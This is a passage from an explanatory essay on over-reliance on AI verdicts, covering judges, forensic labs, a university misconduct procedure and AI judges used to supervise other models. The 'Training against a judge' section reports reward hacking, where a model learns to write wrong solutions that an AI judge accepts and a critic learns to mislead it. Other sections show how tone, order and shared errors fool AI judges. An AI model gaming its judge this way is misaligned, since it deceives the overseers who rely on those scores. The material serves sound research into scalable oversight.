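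Judges seem to prefer this approach to a ban. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports on a panel of three judges who discussed practical limits on AI in their chambers and which responsibilities no judge should delegate. Everlaw, which sells AI tools to lawyers, ran the conference that hosted the panel, so it may not have attracted the most sceptical judges.

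These rules are hard to enforce because the parties usually can't tell whether a judge consulted a chatbot, let alone whether it changed the judge's mind. Newsom published his prompts and the answers, so lawyers and other judges could criticise his method, but the parties had no chance to respond before the decision. A judge who wants to use a chatbot's answer could send both sides the question, the model's name and the full reply before deciding, and invite their objections.

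## Procedures for matching trust to reliability

A judge who shows both sides a chatbot's answer gives them a chance to object, but still has to decide how far to believe it. Researchers call the goal *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting an AI verdict when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure this, points out that someone who always follows an accurate system will perform well without showing appropriate reliance, because she is only complying.

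### Four outcomes

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers record a person's first judgment, show her the AI's verdict and record her final judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes when the person and the AI disagree at first. The table applies them to two invented reviewers, who each disagreed with an AI on 100 yes-or-no cases, 60 of which the AI got right.

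| Outcome | AI verdict | Reviewer's response | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI reliance | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | 45 | 30 |
| Incorrect self-reliance | Right | Keeps own answer | 15 | 30 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | 5 | 20 |
| Correct self-reliance | Wrong | Keeps own answer | 35 | 20 |

Both reviewers switched 50 times and so ended up agreeing with the AI equally often, but A was right in 80 cases and B in only 50. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the share of cases in which people switch as a common measure of reliance, but it is harder to measure whether that reliance is appropriate. A university that keeps only its boards' final decisions can't count the switches.

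People sometimes rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. In every 100 cases, people initially disagreed with a correct AI in about 21 and with a wrong one in about 13. They adopted the correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time. Per 100 cases, they therefore missed about 14 chances to correct themselves and made about three new mistakes by following wrong advice. A remedy that only makes people more sceptical could do harm on tasks like these.

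### Judging before seeing the verdict

If a reviewer writes down her own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, the verdict can't influence that initial judgment, and her note makes it possible to tell whether the verdict later changed her mind.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgment. In their first experiment, 150 online volunteers judged three mock criminal cases from witness statements, and the AI was wrong about the third. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first. A second experiment, with 260 volunteers and nine cases, also found that wrong assessments did more harm when people saw them first. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt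 at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the assessment first.

In the first experiment, the benefit didn't last once the volunteers who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% then answered correctly, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. The wrong assessment mostly made people doubt a judgment they could have got right. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer outright (25 of 150), but another 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, although the witnesses clearly pointed one way.

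Judging before seeing the AI's assessment may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, people who saw correct assessments first were more accurate, but the larger second experiment found no significant difference.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should resolve disagreements between the person and the AI. Berger and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which a person and an AI each judge a case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides when they disagree. In their reanalysis, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

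That average is less reassuring for someone falsely accused. The tiebreakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, and the method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also did worse than AI advice with explanations in some tests on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were only 51% accurate. Lecturers who judge authorship from prose may not do much better, so a second lecturer's impression of Jana's style would be a poor tiebreaker.

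### Revealing information in stages

Forensic scientists control the order of information more strictly. *Context Management Toolbox* proposes linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner also states a level of confidence and can make only limited changes later. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version in which experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

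The FBI's laboratory emphasized a linear approach more after it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* attributes the change at least partly to an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

There is good evidence of the bias this method is meant to prevent. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. It is less clear how much the method reduces errors in everyday casework. Laboratories also had little concrete guidance on using it, according to *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a worksheet from CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics.

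The same principle applies to second opinions. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* reports that, in real cases, firearms examiners disagreed with 42.3% of a colleague's conclusions when they didn't know what the colleague had concluded, but with only 12.5% when they did. This suggests that much of the agreement in ordinary reviews comes from knowing the first answer, though the study doesn't show that blind reviewers were more accurate, because nobody knew the right answers. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call non-blind checking "worse than ineffective" because it can look like independent confirmation. An appeal officer's agreement with a board can mislead in the same way if the officer starts with the board's finding.

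### Forcing a pause or a written reason

*Cognitive forcing functions* are steps that keep people from quickly accepting an AI's answer, such as a checklist, a required delay or a question about why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that these steps reduced overreliance in earlier experiments, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

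Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Requiring a written reason has another weakness, because a board member who has already accepted a score can usually think of a reason to support it.

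In *Invisible Judgments*, US magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) proposes software that would record a judge's first leaning and show it to the judge again later. If the judge's analysis matched that leaning exactly, the judge could then ask whether the leaning had ever been tested. She warns that badly designed software could reinforce the leaning instead, and wants the design validated. She also wants these records protected like a judge's draft opinions. A university would need a similar rule, or board members might write their first notes with a future lawsuit in mind.

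### Showing error rates and confidence

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify invented tissue samples with help from an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. They told some students that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The first group misclassified 13% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, the second 20% and the third 29%. Only the difference between the first and third groups was significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The warning didn't make students less accurate when the AI was right.

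The students who received no figure later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%. This was closer to the true rate of 17% than either other group's estimate, yet these students made the most errors. Evidently, people can know that a system makes mistakes and still not doubt it in a particular case. In a later experiment with a more general warning, people with AI help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

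For a detector, the equivalent of "20% of its recommendations are wrong" is the share of its flags that are wrong. In the earlier worked example, that share was about 9%, not the 1% false positive rate. The share depends on an estimate of the base rate, so the university should give a range.

An average error rate also doesn't indicate which verdicts are wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control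 group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians saw both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also fail if the models shared errors, as detectors sometimes do.

### Explanations

An explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing, even though it should help a reviewer find the flaw. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 past cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists followed GPT-4's main diagnosis when it was wrong.

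| Format of GPT-4's answer | Wrong diagnoses followed | Accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | +12.2 points |

The list of five diagnoses may have looked complete and so discouraged radiologists from considering others. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Radiologists who saw this reasoning followed wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a brief answer.

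*AI Watchdog* cites five other studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In an authorship dispute, an explanation that points to a missing reference meets that condition, but highlighted sentences and a chatbot's remarks about "formulaic transitions" don't, so a board would do better without them.

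### Planted errors and audits

An institution can find out how often its reviewers miss errors by slipping cases with known answers into its normal work. The reviewers must not recognise these cases. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and that the tests they know about tend to be easy.

Houston's crime laboratory disguises its test cases as real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how staff enter invented case details into the police evidence system and put police barcodes on the packages. Analysts could see who had requested each test, so the laboratory had to ask a real officer to submit the requests. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues report in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* that Dutch police submitted 21 cartridge-case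 tests to the national forensic institute as real cases.

The test cases must include innocent ones. Firearms examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of the comparisons in a widely used commercial test. In 2023 the test contained no true matches, and 19% of examiners' answers on the three harder comparisons were false matches. Scurich and Albright report that some examiners had assumed the test must contain a match. Misconduct boards, which see only students already under suspicion, could easily make the same assumption.

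A university could test its boards by sending them essays that volunteers wrote under supervision, with high detector scores attached. If a board upheld none of 20 such flags, its true error rate could still be as high as about 15%, so the university would need to combine several years' results. These planted cases work only when boards review files, because there is no accused student to appear at a hearing. They measure mistakes well, but telling reviewers about their mistakes may not make them more accurate.

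### Training

Training is popular with institutions, and Skitka's results suggest that explaining automation bias can reduce some errors but leaves many others. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those who received answers with planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who received correct ones. All of them had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The separate trial with Pakistani judges didn't test how training affects responses to wrong advice either.

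### A procedure for a misconduct board

Of these remedies, only blind second opinions and planted cases have evidence from professionals' real casework. Physicians took part in the trials of traffic lights, explanations and AI courses, but no patient's care depended on their answers. The evidence for judging first and for stating an error rate comes from online volunteers and students.

The following procedure combines the best-supported remedies. A step is marked "tested" if an experiment or field study supports its main idea in some other task, and "reasoned" if it rests on argument. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, or any of its steps in a case involving a detector flag.

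1. An integrity office, rather than the lecturer, runs the detector. It keeps the score, version and settings, and tests the detector each year on supervised essays. *Reasoned.*
2. The lecturer marks the essay without seeing the score, and notes any concerns and how confident she is about them. *Tested on volunteers, but the benefit disappeared once they saw the AI's answer.*
3. The office arranges short interviews with all flagged students and a random sample of others. The interviewer doesn't know who was flagged. The course rules tell students in advance that this may happen and that a board may use their answers. *Reasoned.*
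4. If the office pursues a case, it gives the student the score and the detector's test results, with time to respond. It also asks for drafts, notes and sources. *Reasoned.*
5. Each board member reads the essay, the drafts and the interview notes without the score, then separately records a provisional view and what would change it. *Tested on volunteers for the recorded view, reasoned for the order of the evidence.*
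6. The office reveals the score, with an estimate of how many flags in similar cases are wrong. Members who change their minds must explain why. The board can't find against the student without some evidence that doesn't depend on the essay's wording. *Tested on students for the error rate, with mixed results for forced reasons, and reasoned for the evidence rule.*
7. Someone with no earlier part in the case hears the appeal. This person reviews the evidence in the same order and reaches a provisional view before reading the board's finding and the student's objections to it. *Tested in real firearms casework, which showed more disagreement but not greater accuracy.*
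8. The office plants files with known answers among the boards' papers, counts the four outcomes and tells members how they did. *Tested as a way to measure errors, reasoned as a way to reduce them.*

In Jana's case, the lecturer would have read the essay before anyone mentioned the 62% figure, and the interviewer would have had no reason to treat her differently from any other student. The random interviews would also show how often honest students struggle to explain their own essays, which a board needs to know before it treats a poor answer as evidence of guilt.

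Interviews and fresh appeals take the most staff time. A university that doesn't have enough staff to hold them for every flagged essay could raise the detector's threshold so that it flags fewer essays, though it would also miss more AI-written ones.

The second step is easy to bypass because lecturers can still use free detectors on their own. The university could require staff to declare every detector or chatbot they consult, but it couldn't reliably enforce this.

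## AI judges in the supervision of AI systems

AI developers have to assess far more model output than their staff could read, so they often give the job to another model. An *AI judge* is an AI model that grades, compares or rules on outputs, often those of another AI model. AI judges are one part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check without help.

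### Why and how developers use AI judges

One reason for using AI judges is the volume of material to review. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of medical advice, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. A doctor who spent three minutes on each of the 4,960 answers would need about 250 hours to read them all.

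The work of AI systems is also getting harder to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers rated the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The workers were not professional fact-checkers, but developers often rely on similar people.

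A typical set-up has six steps:

1. *Task.* The developer chooses a question or job, such as a mathematics problem.
2. *Answer.* The model under training or test responds.
3. *Instructions.* The judge receives the task, the answer and a list of criteria. Ansari and colleagues used accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.
4. *Score.* The judge gives a mark, ranks several answers or says whether an answer is right.
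5. *Use.* In evaluation, the developer uses the scores to compare models. In training, the score becomes a reward, and software adjusts the model so that it produces more high-scoring answers.
6. *Spot check.* A person reads a sample of the answers and scores.

Developers call training a model with rewards from an AI judge *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which the researchers asked the judge about each answer eight times. If the judge accepted the answer six times, the model received a reward of 0.75.

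A developer defers to an AI judge by adopting it without testing it on the kind of task in question. A hospital defers if it picks a model from a table of scores without asking how the scores were produced. The person doing the spot check may defer too, especially if she sees the judge's score before reading the answer, as Jana's lecturer did. In training, nobody considers the individual verdicts, so choosing a judge means accepting thousands of them at once.

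### Preference for a model's own answers

Ansari and colleagues hid the models' names and had each of the eight models rank all the answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects to earlier studies on the grounds that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer avoids this problem. But the measured difference of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far each judge lifts its own answer, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes other models' answers down. If all eight judges lift their own answers by *k* places, the measured difference is 8*k*/7, so the actual lift is about 1.07 places.

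An AI judge may favour its own text because the style is familiar. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger preference where the judge recognised the text as its own. Shared mistakes could also cause this bias, since a model that has learned a false medical fact may state it in an answer and then accept it when judging. Hiding the models' names removes neither cause, and in the medical study, showing the names slightly reduced the bias.

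Not every test finds that judges favour themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used a different measure on 20 models. Eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed almost no bias. A developer therefore has to test each judge rather than correct them all by the same amount.

### Order, length and tone

AI judges that compare two answers used to depend heavily on which answer came first. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question in the same order. The difference was 37 in every 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges. None of the five judges from 2026 exceeded 6.

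Order bias persists in cheaper systems. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. At the median they cost one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, but order affected all eight, despite an instruction to ignore it. Order bias also varies with model size. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost none, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one position about 12 percentage points more often than an unbiased judge would.

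The order of evidence within a case can also affect an AI judge's decision. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases, varying the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.2's. Prompts based on current advice did not reliably remove the effect. Asking for an interim view of guilt also affected the models' final judgments, though not in quite the way it affects people's. Recording a provisional view may help a board member, but asking a model to do so may change its final judgment.

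AI judges differ in how they treat long answers, though developers once worried mainly that judges rewarded them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but all five 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' test penalised padding, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference depends on the model family. Llama and two Gemini models preferred expanded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

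Tone still affects current judges. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also changed the 2026 judges' verdicts. But an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, so some of these changes may have been reasonable. Judges were also less likely to choose an answer with invented citations. Distrusting a fake source is sensible, but the study did not test whether judges also penalise real citations.

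### Susceptibility to argument

The phrase "too persuadable" comes from a June 2026 Legal Futures headline, *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, about the study *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or model versions decided who should win.

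Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either side, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the advocacy had no effect. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 71% of the time, and the best advocate beat the weakest 63% to over 90% of the time.

These figures don't show how often the judges were wrong, because the cases had no agreed right answer and a good judge ought to respond to a better argument. Some of the advantage came from content, since advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. But the effect was small, so presentation may explain much of the rest.

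A low persuadability score is not necessarily a good sign, because a judge that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one may also be hard to persuade. This probably explains why GPT-5-nano, set to minimal reasoning, had the lowest score in the main test. Reversing the order of the parties changed its verdict 58% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from choosing at random. The same reversal changed only 11% of the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable judge.

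### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models try to persuade a judge of different answers, and the judge, a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so a judge who couldn't find an error alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

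Experiments with debate in 2024 gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the two main studies. Khan and colleagues asked questions about a passage that the debaters could read but the judge could not, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues gave weaker AI judges the same information as the debaters, in tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found smaller gains. Some of the benefit in the first study probably came from debaters quoting a text the judge couldn't see. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a 2024 result in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

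In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other contests between a model and its supervisor. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised model grew stronger.

Elasky and colleagues then looked for the conditions under which debate helps. In their setup, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model agrees or disagrees as a critic, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often deferred to it, summarising its criticism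 without checking it. With only five combinations tested, these differences are a plausible explanation of when debate helps, not an established rule.

The best format may also depend on how strong the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but two stronger judges did about 3% worse.

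The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The table shows accuracy before and after reading a debate, for people and for some of the AI judges that started without an implanted belief.

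| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy did not help people, and even after a debate they were only modestly better than chance on questions with two possible answers. The paper's title also overstates the contrast with AI, since most of the models started with much higher accuracy and had less to gain. When the researchers gave the models true or false beliefs in the prompt, so that they too started near 50%, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4.

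Debaters can also win for bad reasons. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, faulty logic or repeated appeals to an early claim. Together these tactics shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, but training a model to win debates would also select for rhetoric that sways judges.

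### Training against a judge

A model in training can learn what its judge gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues showed this in a 2026 experiment using mathematics problems whose answers they withheld from both the model and the judge. When the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy started to fall. It had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

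Adding a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate with the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The lack of a later fall in accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

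The critic could also learn to mislead the judge. In early runs, its replies grew longer and it won almost every time, even against correct solutions, until the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. They expect this to happen unless developers restrict the debaters. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

### Human raters with AI help

Developers can combine an AI judge's verdicts with human judgment. In Jain and colleagues' study of Gemini's sentences, the AI rater's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. They used a majority vote of human raters for the 15% of sentences where the AI was least confident and kept its verdict for the rest. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, even though human votes on all the sentences were only 80.6% accurate.

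The researchers also gave human raters different kinds of AI help with the sentences the AI found difficult. Showing raters only search results and website quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When raters with this help judged the difficult sentences, the combined system's accuracy reached 91.3%.

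Raters who were also shown the AI's reasoning and verdict were up to 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters could weigh quotations for themselves, but a verdict with reasons could pre-empt their judgment. Google DeepMind had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters given a persuasive explanation might "always defer to the AI assistant".

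The best kind of help changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. An assistant that tested well with new raters could therefore reduce the accuracy of experienced ones a few months later.

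Other tasks have produced smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined people with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence didn't reliably identify them.

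On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but did not improve significantly where it was wrong, so they had mostly learned to copy its correct answers rather than catch its mistakes.

### Three judges and a majority vote

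Another common remedy is to ask several AI judges and follow the majority. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The panel is therefore right 97.2% of the time. But if the judges all make the same errors, they always agree, and the panel is right only 90% of the time, like each of its members.

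Real panels fall between fully independent judges and judges that make identical errors. Suppose 5% of cases fool all three judges, and on the rest they err independently, often enough to bring each judge's total error rate to 10%. The majority is then right about 94% of the time. Sharing half of their errors removes more than 40% of the accuracy gained by using three independent judges instead of one.

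Shared errors also make a unanimous verdict less reliable. About one in 730 unanimous verdicts is wrong when the judges' errors are independent, compared with one in ten when their errors are identical and every verdict is therefore unanimous.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among nine models from seven companies. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective independent votes is:

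*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%, while independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' answers that were counted as errors may be defensible. Kohli found that difficult items explained only a small part of the shortfall. Two other collections of sentences gave similar numbers of effective votes, and in one of these collections the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

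Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 AI judge set-ups that labelled products for online shops. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Choosing judges from different companies therefore helps, but doesn't make them independent.

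Letting judges discuss a case can make shared errors worse. In Carro and colleagues' study, the average accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after they discussed a debate, a change that could be due to chance. Panels with different models and assigned personalities improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of identical models, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

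### Comparison with courts and misconduct boards

AI judges reproduce several problems of human institutions. Agreement among nine models can mislead a developer, just as agreement among a lecturer, board and appeal officer can mislead when all three rely on one detector score. A developer often has no right answer to check a verdict against, like a board that never learns who wrote the essay. The developer can test a judge on mathematics, but must then assume that the results carry over to tasks without an answer key.

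Human review can be as nominal in a laboratory as in a university. If an AI judge makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, a person who checks 50 cases has a 61% chance of seeing no serious mistakes. If she does see one, the experiments with teachers and other professionals suggest that she may leave it uncorrected.

But one advantage developers have over courts is that they can rerun a verdict cheaply. A court can't hear the same case repeatedly before judges who remember nothing of the earlier hearings. The 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' test cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments, so developers can afford to repeat a comparison with the answers in the opposite order and treat a changed verdict as a warning. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same, but on only 47–51% of those where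 it changed.

Rerunning an AI judge reveals unstable verdicts but misses errors that it repeats each time. A judge that always favours its own model's answers may do so whichever order the answers appear in, and the stable verdicts in that study were still wrong at least 31% of the time. How developers handle conflicting verdicts also affects accuracy. In *Judging the Judges*, a method based on swapping the order of the answers made three models 6.5 to 11.1 points less accurate on questions designed to mislead judges.

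Developers can also plant thousands of test cases with known answers, whereas a university would need years to plant enough test files among its boards' papers. Developers can learn what would have happened with rejected answers as well as accepted ones, which avoids the selective labels problem that researchers faced with bail decisions.

Finally, developers can *control the mix of cases*. The reliability of a judge's verdicts, like that of a detector's flags, depends on the base rate. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 80% of all answers are correct, 95% of the answers it accepts will be correct. If only 20% of all answers are correct, that figure falls to 54%. Unlike a misconduct board, which can't choose its cases, a developer can build a test set that is half correct and half wrong, measure both error rates and avoid using the judge on tasks where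 most answers are likely to be wrong.

Training reduces this advantage. A model in training does something very like submitting thousands of essays to the same board and adjusting its style after each verdict, which a student can't do. A judge that passed its tests in the first week may fail on the answers the model writes in the fourth, so the developer needs to keep testing the judge on the model's latest work.

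### Where checking can replace deference

In a few areas, a simpler program can check the work, so nobody has to defer to an AI judge. The clearest example is formal mathematical proof. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, which is precise enough for software to process. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step against fixed logical rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if the model that wrote the proof is usually wrong.

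People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If the assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows, and the proof checker will accept a proof that is valid but worthless. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually much easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument. The checker is also far simpler than a language model, and anyone can run it again.

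Other automatic checks cover less than AI judges do. The answer key in Kenton and colleagues' experiment checked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could pass. Software tests check a program only on the inputs tried, so they may miss faults that appear on other inputs. A model trained to pass such checks can learn to exploit these gaps.

Developers have no complete check for much of the work they want to supervise. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. Judging authorship from the text alone is another such task.

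People can sometimes check parts of such work. A program can confirm that a quotation in a summary appears in the source, though not that the summary includes everything important. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this approach, in which an AI divided difficult questions into smaller ones and people answered those it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual searches, but did not rise on three tests of whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions dealt with the topic of the conversation rather than whether the speaker was lying.
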